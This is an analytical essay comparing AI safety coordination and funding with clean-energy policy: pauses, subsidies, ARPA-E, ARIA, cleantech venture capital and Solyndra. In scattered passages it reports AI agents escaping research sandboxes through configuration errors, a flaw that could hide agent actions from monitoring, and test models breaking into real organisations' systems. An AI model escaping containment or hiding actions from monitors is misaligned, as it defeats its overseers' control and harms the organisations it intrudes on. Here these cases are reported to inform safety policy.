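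The Norwegian government could have avoided its mistake by making the plant's permit depend on working capture equipment. An AI rule could similarly allow a release only after an independent tester confirms that the safeguard works, and withdraw permission if someone later defeats the safeguard. Withdrawing permission is useful when a company runs the model on its own computers, but nobody can recall copies of a model's weights once the company has published them.

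## What changes when a few companies, not millions of buyers, decide?

A household can install solar panels without anyone else's agreement. It compares the price with its electricity bill, and power companies and importers in poorer countries make similar comparisons. Each panel can displace some fossil fuel even if the neighbours don't buy any. By contrast, the leaders of a handful of companies choose the safety measures for frontier models. They consider price, but also delay, trade secrets, lawsuits, and what regulators and their own staff will say.

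In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how recruitment can spread a safety practice. When recruits choose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few of these conversations, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to fit in. Amodei also concedes that a company has more of this influence when it leads the field, and that staying ahead speeds up everyone else. Leading in solar panel manufacturing doesn't have this drawback, because it doesn't make coal plants more dangerous.

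A subsidy that makes a safeguard cheaper may change little at a company that objects mainly to the delay it causes. But a government that persuades five chief executives to adopt the safeguard changes practice across most frontier AI development.

### How the risks add up

A tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage whoever emits it. If nine of ten equal emitters cut their emissions by 98% and the tenth cuts nothing, the total still falls by 88%.

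Suppose ten AI developers each have a 5% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. If these risks are independent, so that one developer's failure doesn't change the chance of another's, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If nine developers cut their own risk to 0.1%, the total falls to 1 − (0.999⁹ × 0.95), or about 5.9%, nearly all of it from the tenth developer.

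The yearly chance of catastrophe falls from 40% to 5.9%, which is proportionally almost as large as the fall in emissions, but what remains is much worse. A world with 12% of its former emissions would warm far more slowly, while a 5.9% yearly risk adds up to about 45% over ten years. More safety work at the nine careful developers would barely help, because removing their risk would still leave 5%. Halving the tenth developer's risk would bring the total down to 3.4%. Public money would therefore do the most good at the tenth developer, which is probably the least interested in taking it.

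These results assume that failures are independent, and they change if failures share a cause. Jensen and colleagues also consider a race in which only the winner can cause a disaster, which gives a different result again.

| How the risks combine | All ten developers at 5% | Nine at 0.1%, one at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 40% | 5.9% |
| One shared cause makes developers fail together | 5% | 5% |
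| Only the winner can cause a catastrophe, and all are equally likely to win | 5% | 0.6% |

If every developer uses the same flawed training method, they may all fail in the same year. In that case, improvements by nine of the ten don't lower the chance that at least one fails, because the tenth still fails as often as before. If only the winner matters, a careful majority greatly reduces the risk, unless careless developers are more likely to win. A careless developer with a 50% chance of winning would raise the risk from 0.6% to about 2.6%.

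Misuse doesn't fit any of the rows well, because attackers can choose the tenth developer's model and so push its risk above 5%. But the nine careful developers might reduce that risk by using their own models to repair software and detect attacks.

### Pauses and pledges in 2026

The main advantage of having only a few companies is that they can talk to each other. A climate treaty has to satisfy nearly 200 governments, whereas an agreement among the main American AI developers would have to satisfy only a handful of companies. In 2026 those companies began to act as if such an agreement were possible.

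*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. A day later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have. It also called for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and for governments to seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else. Altman endorsed the plan and supported access for independent evaluators, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*.

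OpenAI soon stopped training its most capable models, after one used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, then fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. METR and Redwood Research found more weaknesses in a separate review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not checked the patches.

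Anthropic's main step, in November, was to postpone pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It cited no specific incident as the reason. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

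Anthropic's six-week training delay was a real sacrifice in a close race and seems to have been useful for security, but it was much too short to show that companies would accept a long pause. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that speed, even if the delay had stopped all progress for six weeks, the company would still have advanced about 1.8 times as far over the year as it did the year before. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that smaller research projects continued, so some progress was still being made during the delay.

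Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares, which had been listed for less than two weeks, rose 16% on the day of the announcement. But on the same day a broker recommended the shares and the company joined a major share index, so the rise may have had nothing to do with the delay.

### Why one company can spoil it

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, but nobody can enforce it in court. Anthropic's Dario Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that a single company breaking its voluntary commitments could endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He therefore wants Congress to make the rules compulsory.

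Amodei's own company, Anthropic, shows how easily a promise can change. In February 2026, it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of more capable models. It dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Nine months later, it voluntarily delayed a model. This is evidence that a company can do more than it has promised, but Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents the new measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

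The evaluators' access also seems narrower than the companies first promised. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic and OpenAI with letting evaluators in, but says neither gives them as much access as employees have, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, also disagrees with Amodei and Altman. UA.News notes that Nvidia earns its money by selling the equipment that new models need.

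Even willing companies have to agree on what to limit. On the day Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI proposed limiting how far AI may surpass human intelligence and raising the limits as safety methods improve. It suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But companies calculate perplexity differently, as OpenAI's chief scientist admits. OpenAI also did not say what should happen to a company that exceeds the limit.

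Competition law is another obstacle that solar buyers never faced. If rivals agree to slow down, a court might treat them as a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such a deal would be legal. Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the antitrust debate suggests. Shared tests and incident reports are presumably easier to defend than a shared production limit. Amodei expects that some kinds of coordination on the pace of development will need government support.

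### How long will there be only a few?

An agreement among a few companies is most useful while nobody else can build comparable models. Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and that their models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone who downloads one of these models can decide what safeguards to use.

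Suppose one American company reaches a dangerous capability in January. By Amodei's figures, its closest rivals would probably have it by the spring, and Chinese developers between July and the following January. If one of them published the weights, the decision about how to use that capability could pass from one management team to many thousands of people within about a year. A six-week delay by the leaders would shorten a lead of 6 to 12 months by about an eighth to a quarter, if the followers kept moving at the same speed.

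If a leading AI company holds back a release, its followers may slow down too, because they can train their models on the leading model's answers, a technique called distillation. Amodei wants stronger measures against distillation, a block on shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and an end to remote access from China to data centres. If these measures worked, they would give the leading companies more time to be careful. On this view, a voluntary slowdown by a few companies depends on binding limits for others.

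### Should governments subsidise careful developers?

With few developers, a government could try to help the careful ones win. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, studied a race in which developers can take precautions, which cost money and time, or skip them and move s times as fast. A careless winner loses everything it has gained with probability p. When the prize is large, carelessness spreads even though careful development would be better for the group if

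1 − 1/s < p < 1 − 1/(3s)

If careless developers move 50% faster, this range runs from 33% to 78%. Below 33%, speed is worth the risk in the model, so punishing fast developers can hold back useful innovation. In several scenarios, rewarding careful developers by helping them move faster avoids this problem. Copying the other developer's last move, which supports cooperation in many other games, made no difference.

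This is encouraging for subsidies, but in the model a disaster harms only the developer that causes it. If outsiders suffer too, society should want precautions at risks well below 33%, and the case for penalties is stronger.

Jensen and colleagues examined a particular subsidy, cheaper computing power. Each developer divides its computing power between performance (X_p) and safety (X_s), with these results:

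performance = B · X_p^β

safety = A · X_s^α · performance^(−θ)

Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a value of 19 means a 95% chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive the developer is, α and β measure how quickly extra computing power improves safety and performance, respectively, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If the developers are identical, cheaper computing lowers safety exactly when θ is greater than α/β.

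For example, let α and β both be 0.5, and let every developer use twice as much computing power, divided as before. If θ is 2, the odds of safety fall from 19 to about 13.4, and the risk of disaster rises from 5% to 6.9%. If θ is 0.5, the risk falls to 4.2%. Nobody knows the value of θ for frontier AI, so a general subsidy for computing power could raise or lower the risk.

A subsidy for one developer raises the question of which one. With two developers and a moderate subsidy, the answer depends on how they differ:

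| Difference between the developers | Better one to subsidise | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| One gets more performance from the same computing power | The more productive one | Performance makes safety much harder to achieve |
| The same | The less productive one | Performance makes safety little harder, or even easier, and each developer adds an independent risk |
| One thinks safety is much harder to achieve | The one that thinks it is hard | The two disagree greatly, and only the winner can cause a disaster |
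| One expects to lose more in a disaster | Often the less worried one | Varies with the other assumptions |

The last row is surprising. If the government helps the more worried developer, its rival may cut corners to keep up. If it helps the less worried one, that developer gains a lead and can put more effort into safety, while the more worried one is less willing to cut corners to keep up. But when higher performance makes safety very hard to achieve, even the better choice in the first row leaves the world less safe than no subsidy would.

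In the model, a very large subsidy avoids these problems because the favoured developer no longer has to worry about competitors and can spend heavily on safety. But this result assumes that the developer wants only to win and gains nothing from building a more capable system than winning requires. Such a subsidy would also mean that a government chose a near-monopolist, and OpenAI, among others, argues against letting one company dominate. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by solving many numerical cases rather than proving them, so the conditions they identify are a better guide than any exact threshold.

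A solar subsidy doesn't need this much care, because a panel displaces fossil power no matter which factory made it. For AI, it may be safer to pay for conduct than to choose a company to support. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts that give a developer cheaper computing power in return for committing to a level of safety. Embedded evaluators could check whether the developer met that commitment, if they got the access they were promised.

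## Could an agency like ARPA-E fund AI safety research?

A government that doesn't want to choose between developers could pay outside researchers to invent better safety methods. The United States has tried something similar in energy with the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), which funds ideas too risky for most private investors. The start-ups it backed were unusually inventive, but there is little evidence that they did better in business than similar companies.

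### How ARPA-E works

The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) traces the agency to a 2005 report by the Academies, which advise the US government on science. The report recommended that Congress create the agency, and Congress did so in 2007 to overcome "long-term and high-risk technological barriers" in energy. ARPA-E received its first money, $400 million, from the economic stimulus law in 2009.

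ARPA-E was modelled on DARPA, the military research agency. A conventional science funder usually funds the proposals that outside experts score highest. ARPA-E instead hires technical experts as programme directors for a few years and gives them unusual freedom. *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) describes how a director finds a technical problem that other funders overlook, designs a programme around it and chooses the projects. Earlier research found that the director's judgement influenced these choices more than reviewers' scores did. The director then follows each project closely and can change or end an award if the work goes badly. ARPA-E also helps its teams prepare to sell what they invent.

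This led ARPA-E to fund a different mix of technologies. Of the 25 young companies it funded in 2010, nine worked on energy storage, a field that accounted for only 6% of American cleantech start-ups. It backed just one solar start-up, while the Department of Energy's main clean-energy office backed eight.

An agency that takes big risks will have many failures, which makes it an easy target for budget cuts. In 2017, the Trump administration proposed cutting ARPA-E's budget by 93%, arguing that private companies were better placed to do the work, Inside Climate News reported. A Senate subcommittee rejected the plan, according to ITIF's *ARPA-E* (2017), a think-tank report. In 2020, Goldstein and colleagues still described a White House proposal to end the agency's funding.

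### Did the funded companies do better?

The National Academies reviewed ARPA-E's first six years at the request of Congress. Their press release, *ARPA-E Making Progress Toward Achieving Mission, Says New Assessment* (2017), reports that the agency had funded research nobody else was supporting at the time, and that some projects later attracted private or other public money. The reviewers thought it was too early to tell whether any of this work would transform energy (Ambrose 2017, *National Academies Report Affirms ARPA-E's Early Progress*).

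Goldstein and colleagues looked for effects of ARPA-E funding in data they collected on 1,287 US cleantech companies founded between 2005 and 2010, including 25 that ARPA-E funded in 2010. They compared these 25 with applicants that ARPA-E had rejected but publicly encouraged, with start-ups funded by the Department of Energy's main clean-energy office, and with companies in neither group. Their estimates adjust for each company's age, technology, earlier patents and earlier venture capital.

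| Outcome | ARPA-E winners, compared with other cleantech start-ups | Rejected applicants, compared with other cleantech start-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Patents filed, 2011–2014 | About twice as many | No clear difference |
| Venture capital raised, 2011–2017 | No clear difference | About a tenth as much |
| Sale of the company or stock-market listing | No clear difference | Less likely |
| Survival to 2019 | No clear difference | Less likely |

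Money alone doesn't seem to explain the extra patents, because start-ups funded by the main clean-energy office filed no more patents than other companies. But ARPA-E may have picked companies that would have been more inventive anyway. Of its winners, 56% had already raised venture capital, compared with 18% of the rejected applicants. The researchers could adjust for that difference, but not for things that only a programme director saw, such as the quality of a proposal. ARPA-E also celebrates patents and may encourage its companies to file them, so the doubled patent count may overstate how much more they invented.

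The business results are very uncertain because the sample is so small. Winners raised an estimated 1.9 times as much venture capital as similar companies, but the plausible range is 0.7 to 5.1 times. This doesn't show that the awards had no effect.

The winners clearly did better than the rejected applicants. One explanation is that ARPA-E attracts companies with risky and expensive plans, and an award lets them catch up with other companies. The rejected companies in the sample may also have had unusually few other options, since they had agreed to let ARPA-E publicise their unfunded projects. They account for fewer than a fifth of the rejected applications.

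Investors use the term "valley of death" for the gap between a working prototype and a product that sells. A company with a better battery still needs a factory, which costs far more than a research grant can cover. Physics Today's *ARPA-E can't reach the promised land alone* reports that the researchers think attracting that investment requires further government programmes and market incentives. Germany's guaranteed tariff for solar power was one such incentive.

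### ARIA changes course

The closest thing to an ARPA-E programme for AI safety is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is running from 2024 to late 2027. Like ARPA-E, ARIA gives its programme directors wide discretion.

The original plan was to place a "gatekeeper" between a powerful AI and the world. For an electricity grid, for example, engineers would build a mathematical model of the grid and specify what must not happen, such as a blackout. An AI would propose how to run the grid and supply a proof that its plan kept the risk below an agreed limit. A small, trusted program would then check the proof, which is much easier than finding it. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI* that successful demonstrations were meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through such gatekeepers. The programme was therefore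 partly an attempt to make that restriction practical.

ARIA has since cancelled two large parts of the plan. The first was an £18 million award to a non-profit that would have developed the necessary AI. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's first director, David Dalrymple, says he told colleagues shortly before the application deadline that he would probably select nobody. By then he expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the same abilities soon. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop, and the chief executive agreed to stop.

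The second was a planned round of demonstrations in physical systems. According to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, they were meant to show a safer way of offering AI than a general-purpose chat service. The plan assumed that companies might keep high-risk AI from general release, and ARIA concluded that this assumption had proved false. Ammann, who took over as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on tools for writing secure software, a move from safety technology towards defensive technology.

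These tools rely on formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program meets its specification. A proof covers every case, not just the ones somebody tests. In an earlier DARPA programme, verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, including a manned helicopter. But the effort of writing proofs has grown quickly with the size of the program, and ARIA hopes that AI agents can do most of this work. People would still have to write or check the specification, and a proof offers little protection if the specification leaves out the weakness an attacker uses.

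Teams in the current round will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group will attack each system they build. From earlier work, ARIA highlights a team that interviewed more than 80 people in the drug industry and built mathematical models of its supply chains. This is useful groundwork but a long way from a verified system that a hospital or power company depends on.

Cancelling the £18 million award was probably a good decision, and a committee bound to its original plan might have spent the money anyway. But Dalrymple's programme also faced a difficulty that ARPA-E rarely did. It was less than two years old when progress elsewhere made a large part of it seem unnecessary, whereas a director who backs a new kind of battery can expect the problem it addresses to still exist in five years.

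### The Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a more conventional fund, the Alignment Project. It awarded its first grants in February 2026, to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The fund totals about £27 million, or £450,000 per project. Researchers can also get computing power and, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*, mentoring from AISI's scientists.

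The projects draw on fields as different as economics and computational complexity. Complexity theorists study how a weak checker can verify the work of a far more powerful problem-solver, and people will face much the same task if AI systems become more capable than humans. None of the projects has had a full year to produce results, so it is too soon to judge them.

An ARPA-style director concentrates money on one goal, while the Alignment Project spreads it over many ideas. Spreading it is reasonable when researchers disagree about which approach will work, but nobody may be responsible for combining the results into something a developer could use.

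OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes the company as saying that its money does not influence which projects AISI selects. Anthropic and Microsoft also back the fund. AISI also tests frontier models, so it would be in an awkward position if its research fund came to depend on the companies whose models it tests.

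American science agencies have funded AI safety research too. In 2023, the National Science Foundation announced about $11 million in grants for research on safe AI systems, partly paid for by Open Philanthropy, a private funder. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge was larger, but it funded automated software repair.

### Public money beside company money

In October 2026, the British government announced around £600 million for AI. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) divides the security funding into £165 million for protection against biological threats, £130 million for cyber defence and £120 million for AISI. Only AISI's share goes mainly to work on AI systems, and it has to cover testing and technical standards as well as research. Britain is therefore putting more than twice as much new money into defensive technology as into AISI.

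Part of the support for the biological programme is not cash. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes a new laboratory with up to £300 million in backing, of which £100 million is public funding and up to £200 million comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies' contribution takes the form of credits and model access. Credits are useful to a laboratory that needs frontier models, but they can't be used to pay biologists' salaries, and they probably cost the companies less to provide than their stated value.

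Even the larger sums are small compared with what developers spend. Anthropic alone had more than $12 billion of operating expenses last year, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. At that rate, it spends the equivalent of the Alignment Project's £27 million in little more than a day, and of AISI's extra £120 million in about five days. Most of Anthropic's spending is not on safety, but if 1% were, that would be about £90 million a year, more than three times the Alignment Project's total funding.

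A public agency can't outspend the developers, so it has to look for work they neglect. OpenAI says that frontier developers are in the best position to do research that needs advanced models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders can explore ideas that don't fit any company's plans. Some of those ideas would matter most if today's methods stop working as AI improves. A company has little commercial reason to prepare for that, especially if its current methods are good enough for its next release.

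### Would the model suit AI safety?

Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues argue in *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2019) that the ARPA model suits research that serves a definite mission and explores young technologies with a lot of room to improve, in a field where good ideas struggle to find funding. The agency also needs the freedom to hire whom it wants and to trust its programme directors. Goldstein, a co-author, warned in comments published by the University of Cambridge that there is no evidence the model would work as a general fund for science.

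AI safety has many early-stage ideas, and some of them struggle to get funding. Not every neglected idea is a good candidate, however, because frontier companies may solve the problem anyway, as ARIA found. Before backing a project, a director should ask whether a developer would do the work within two years for its own reasons. A developer is more likely to do so if the method also makes models more useful, and less likely if the research addresses failures that don't yet bother customers, such as a model that behaves well only when it detects a test.

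Setting a definite goal is harder because AI safety as a whole has no agreed unit of measurement, but a director could choose a narrower goal. For example, an agency could secretly train some models to misbehave in rare situations, mix them with normal ones, and pay teams to develop methods that identify 90% of the altered models while wrongly flagging at most 1% of the normal ones. The director would know when to stop because failure would be obvious, but success would be harder to interpret, since a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

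The model also depends on finding a few very good directors. Frontier companies want the same people and can pay them far more than a government usually does. ARIA found two directors with a clear vision, but it may be difficult to do the same for ten programmes. People with the right knowledge also move between government and industry. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) quotes an Anthropic executive, formerly the prime minister's AI adviser, praising Britain's new laboratory. A director who chooses projects mostly on personal judgement needs strict rules about financial interests, including shares in a former employer.

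Companies funded by ARPA-E could build a prototype battery without permission from a large battery maker. An alignment researcher who wants to study the most capable models has to ask a developer for access, and the developer may refuse or exclude some topics. Open-weight models only partly solve this, because some problems may appear only in the most capable systems.

An agency could negotiate access to closed models for all its researchers, so that each team would not have to do so alone. The agreement should let them publish unfavourable results and keep working even if the company dislikes the project. In Britain, AISI may be the best body to arrange this, since it already tests frontier models. Cheaper computing power would also help, but it would not give researchers access to closed models.

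### Who would use the results?

ARPA-E's record suggests that finding users for the results would be the hardest part. An AI safety method doesn't need a factory, and the agency could require researchers to publish it freely, as ARIA generally does with its toolkit. That removes much of the cost of reaching the market, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will want to use the method.

For some kinds of research, the government is the customer. AISI needs better ways to test models, and European regulators need them to enforce the AI Act. An agency could give a new test to AISI as soon as it worked, and the test would be useful even if every developer disliked it. Verified software also has likely users, such as power companies and air traffic controllers, who need to keep attackers out. Model testing and verified software therefore seem the best subjects for a first programme.

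Developers will readily adopt a method that changes the frontier models themselves if it is cheap and improves their product, but one that makes a model safer and also 10% slower could go unused for years. The agency could make adoption more likely by recruiting a developer at the start and getting it to promise a full-scale trial of any method that meets an agreed standard. Promising methods would then at least be tested on models larger than the small ones most outside researchers have to use.

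After a successful trial, the government could create a market by requiring the method in the AI systems it buys. Like the German tariff, but on a smaller scale, this would give developers a paying customer for the safer version. That might be enough to bring the method into general use if it added little cost and developers could sell the same version to everyone. If the method made the product noticeably worse, developers could sell the safer version to the government and a version without it to everyone else. A larger research budget would not help then, and only a rule that covered all customers would bring the method into general use.

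## What does the cleantech investment bust say about funding AI safety companies?

A start-up that sells a safety method needs customers who want it. Venture capitalists, who buy stakes in young companies hoping for a large profit, learned how much this matters in clean energy. *Venture Capital and Cleantech* (Gaddy, Sivaram and colleagues, 2017) estimates that they invested more than $25 billion in clean-energy start-ups between 2006 and 2011 and got back less than half.

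A venture fund typically backs 10 to 20 companies and expects most of them to fail. If a fund puts $10 million into each of 15 companies, and 12 fail while two just return the money, the last one has to return $130 million, or 13 times the investment, for the fund to break even. The fund usually has about ten years to do this.

Rising oil prices and new subsidies persuaded investors that clean energy could produce such winners. In a working paper with the same title, Gaddy, Sivaram and O'Sullivan (2016) estimated early investors' returns on each type of company.

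| Type of company | Returned per dollar invested |
|---|---|
| Energy software | About $3.50 |
| Finance for projects such as solar farms | 25 cents |
| Other, such as efficiency consultants | 20 cents |
| New materials, chemicals or processes | 17 cents |
| New combinations of existing hardware | 5 cents |

These figures are rough because many deals were private. The researchers assumed that early investors owned 12% of a company when it was sold or listed, and they counted a company as worthless if it had raised no money for three years. The software result also depends heavily on Nest, a maker of smart thermostats that Google bought for $3.2 billion. Companies that raised their first large round in 2010 returned an average of 45% a year with Nest included, but lost 23% a year without it.

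Gaddy and colleagues blame the losses mainly on a poor fit between clean energy and venture capital. New materials took longer to perfect than investors were willing to wait, and companies needed factories costing hundreds of millions of dollars before the technology was finished. They then had to sell a commodity at thin margins. Medical start-ups also need time and money, but large drug companies often buy them before their products are ready, whereas energy companies rarely bought clean-energy start-ups that early.

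### Too much capital or too few customers?

Van den Heuvel and Popp (2022) put more weight on customers in *The Role of Venture Capital and Governments in Clean Energy*, a later study of about 149,000 American start-ups in energy, computing and biotechnology. If high capital needs were the main problem, energy companies built around software should have kept doing well, because the successful ones raised only about half as much after their first large round as other clean-energy companies did.

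Digital energy companies backed by venture capital did well at first. Among digital energy companies founded between 2003 and 2009, those that received venture capital were 44 percentage points more likely to be sold or go public than those that did not. For companies founded between 2010 and 2016, the difference was only 12 points and could have been chance. Biotechnology companies, which needed nearly as much capital as energy hardware companies, continued to reward investors.

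Van den Heuvel and Popp tested the importance of demand using the January 2010 election in which the Republican Scott Brown unexpectedly won a US Senate seat. His win made it very unlikely that the Waxman-Markey climate bill would become law. Clean energy's share of start-ups raising their first large round fell from 4.9% in the nine months before the election to 3.7% in the nine months after. Companies funded just before the election also did worse later, perhaps because investors had accepted weaker companies while they expected a carbon cap.

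This is weak evidence, since the sample contains only 34 clean-energy companies and the drop amounts to a handful of them. Among companies funded within six months of the election, those funded before it were much less likely to raise another round. With a nine-month window, the difference is smaller and no longer statistically significant.

The two explanations overlap, since margins are thin partly because customers won't pay extra for clean power. Weak demand better explains why digital energy companies later disappointed investors, while high capital requirements help explain why each failure cost so much. Van den Heuvel and Popp also find that very large returns were rarer in clean energy. The best clean-energy investment in their data returned 56 times the money invested, while 36 computing companies returned more than 100 times.

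Society could still benefit when cleantech investors lost money. The cheap Chinese panels that ruined American solar start-ups also made solar power affordable. Similarly, if every developer copied an AI safety company's best method, the company might go bankrupt, but the public would still benefit.

### Solyndra and the federal loan programme

The best-known failure, Solyndra, involved public money as well. The Californian company, founded in 2005, made cylindrical solar panels for flat commercial roofs. The cylinders could catch light from several directions, including light reflected off the roof, and needed no polysilicon, the purified silicon in ordinary panels.

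That was a big advantage while polysilicon was scarce. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Market Dynamics That May Have Contributed to Solyndra's Bankruptcy* (2011), the price of polysilicon reached about $460 a kilogram in early 2008, which added nearly $3 a watt to the cost of an ordinary panel. Suppliers then expanded production, and by early 2009 the price had fallen to between $50 and $70. At $50, the silicon cost about 33 cents a watt.

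The US Department of Energy guaranteed a $535 million loan for Solyndra's new factory in September 2009, after most of this decline. Around that time, Solyndra was selling panels for $3.24 a watt that cost more than $6 a watt to make. It hoped a larger factory would lower its costs, but it was aiming for a price of $2.00 to $2.35 a watt, and by August 2011 other panels sold for less than $1.20. European governments were also cutting the subsidies that its main customers relied on. Solyndra filed for bankruptcy in September 2011, having drawn $527 million of the loan.

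The US Department of Energy had also misjudged Solyndra. Its Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy’s Loan Guarantee to Solyndra, Inc* (2015) concludes that the company gave officials misleading information and that they missed chances to notice this. Solyndra claimed $2.2 billion of orders, overstating the total by at least $700 million, according to PV Tech's *Solyndra used misleading information to get US$500 million loan* (2015).

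The loan programme as a whole did much better. The US Department of Energy's *Portfolio* page gives its results up to 30 September 2025:

| Loan programme | Amount |
|---|---|
| Paid out to borrowers | $49.0 billion |
| Principal repaid | $17.3 billion |
| Interest received | $6.2 billion |
| Actual and estimated losses | $1.03 billion (2.1% of the amount paid out) |

Solyndra accounts for about half of the losses. The department doesn't subtract the government's borrowing costs from the interest, so the interest is not all profit. About $31 billion was still outstanding, so losses could rise. Even so, a 2.1% loss rate is low for a programme that lends to new kinds of energy projects.

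The political damage from Solyndra's failure was much larger than the financial loss. Bloomberg reported that congressional Republicans investigated and that the failure became an issue in the 2012 presidential campaign. In the 2022 fiscal year, the US Department of Energy (2023) closed its first loans since 2015 under its two main lending schemes, though Solyndra may not have been the main reason for the gap.

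Good repayments did not protect the programme from a change of government either. In January 2026, the US Department of Energy announced in *Energy Department Reins in Over $83 Billion in Biden-Era Loans* (2026) that it was restructuring, revising or eliminating most of the $104 billion of loans and commitments it had inherited. It objected that the previous administration had closed or committed $85 billion of this between the 2024 election and the inauguration. A public fund for AI safety companies should therefore publish its expected failure rate before its first loss, but it would still need support from more than one party.

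### How AI safety companies compare

AI safety companies need much less capital than solar manufacturers. Irregular, which tests whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks, announced $80 million in funding in September 2025. The solar manufacturer Solyndra had raised more than $1.5 billion. Earlier in 2025, Goodfire announced $50 million from investors including Anthropic for interpretability, the study of how models work internally. But the later record of digital energy companies suggests that low capital needs don't help much if too few customers want the product.

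AI safety companies vary widely in how long they take to earn their first revenue. A testing company can sell an evaluation within months, because developers already need tests for each new model. An interpretability company is more like one developing a new battery material, because researchers may need years to find out whether a method works reliably on the most capable models.

The number of possible customers varies too. Thousands of banks, hospitals and software companies might pay to protect their own AI systems from attackers, and they would suffer much of the damage if they didn't. Only a handful of developers can buy a test of whether a frontier model might escape human control. A testing company with five equally large customers would lose a fifth of its revenue if one left, so it has a strong reason not to offend any of them. Venture capitalists will probably invest mostly in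 AI security, leaving public funders to pay for tests of rarer and larger dangers.

AI safety companies have potential buyers, which many cleantech companies lacked. In March 2026, OpenAI announced it would buy Promptfoo, whose software tests AI applications for security flaws. Acquisitions like this reward early investors and may get a safety tool into wider use. However, a developer that buys an independent evaluator removes an outside check on itself, and its rivals may stop using the evaluator. A government that funds such a company could ask for the right to keep using its tests after a sale.

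### When the tester causes the harm

Customers also need to know whether a safety company does good work. In 2026, some of the world's most technically skilled customers failed to notice that a configuration error had left the models in Irregular's tests connected to the internet. The models, which Irregular had meant to isolate, broke into real organisations' systems.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, as Hamit (2026) reports in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*. It found these cases by searching 141,006 test runs. The models had been doing exercises against targets that were supposed to be simulated, and Anthropic found no evidence that they were pursuing goals of their own. OpenAI and Meta disclosed similar incidents within a week.

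On 7 August, Irregular declined to say whether the error had affected any other customers (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). The public learned about Google's case only in September. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular had told all four developers in late July and regards the breaches as a single issue. A testing company may have good reasons to let its customers make their own announcements, but this meant outsiders waited weeks to learn how far the problem had spread.

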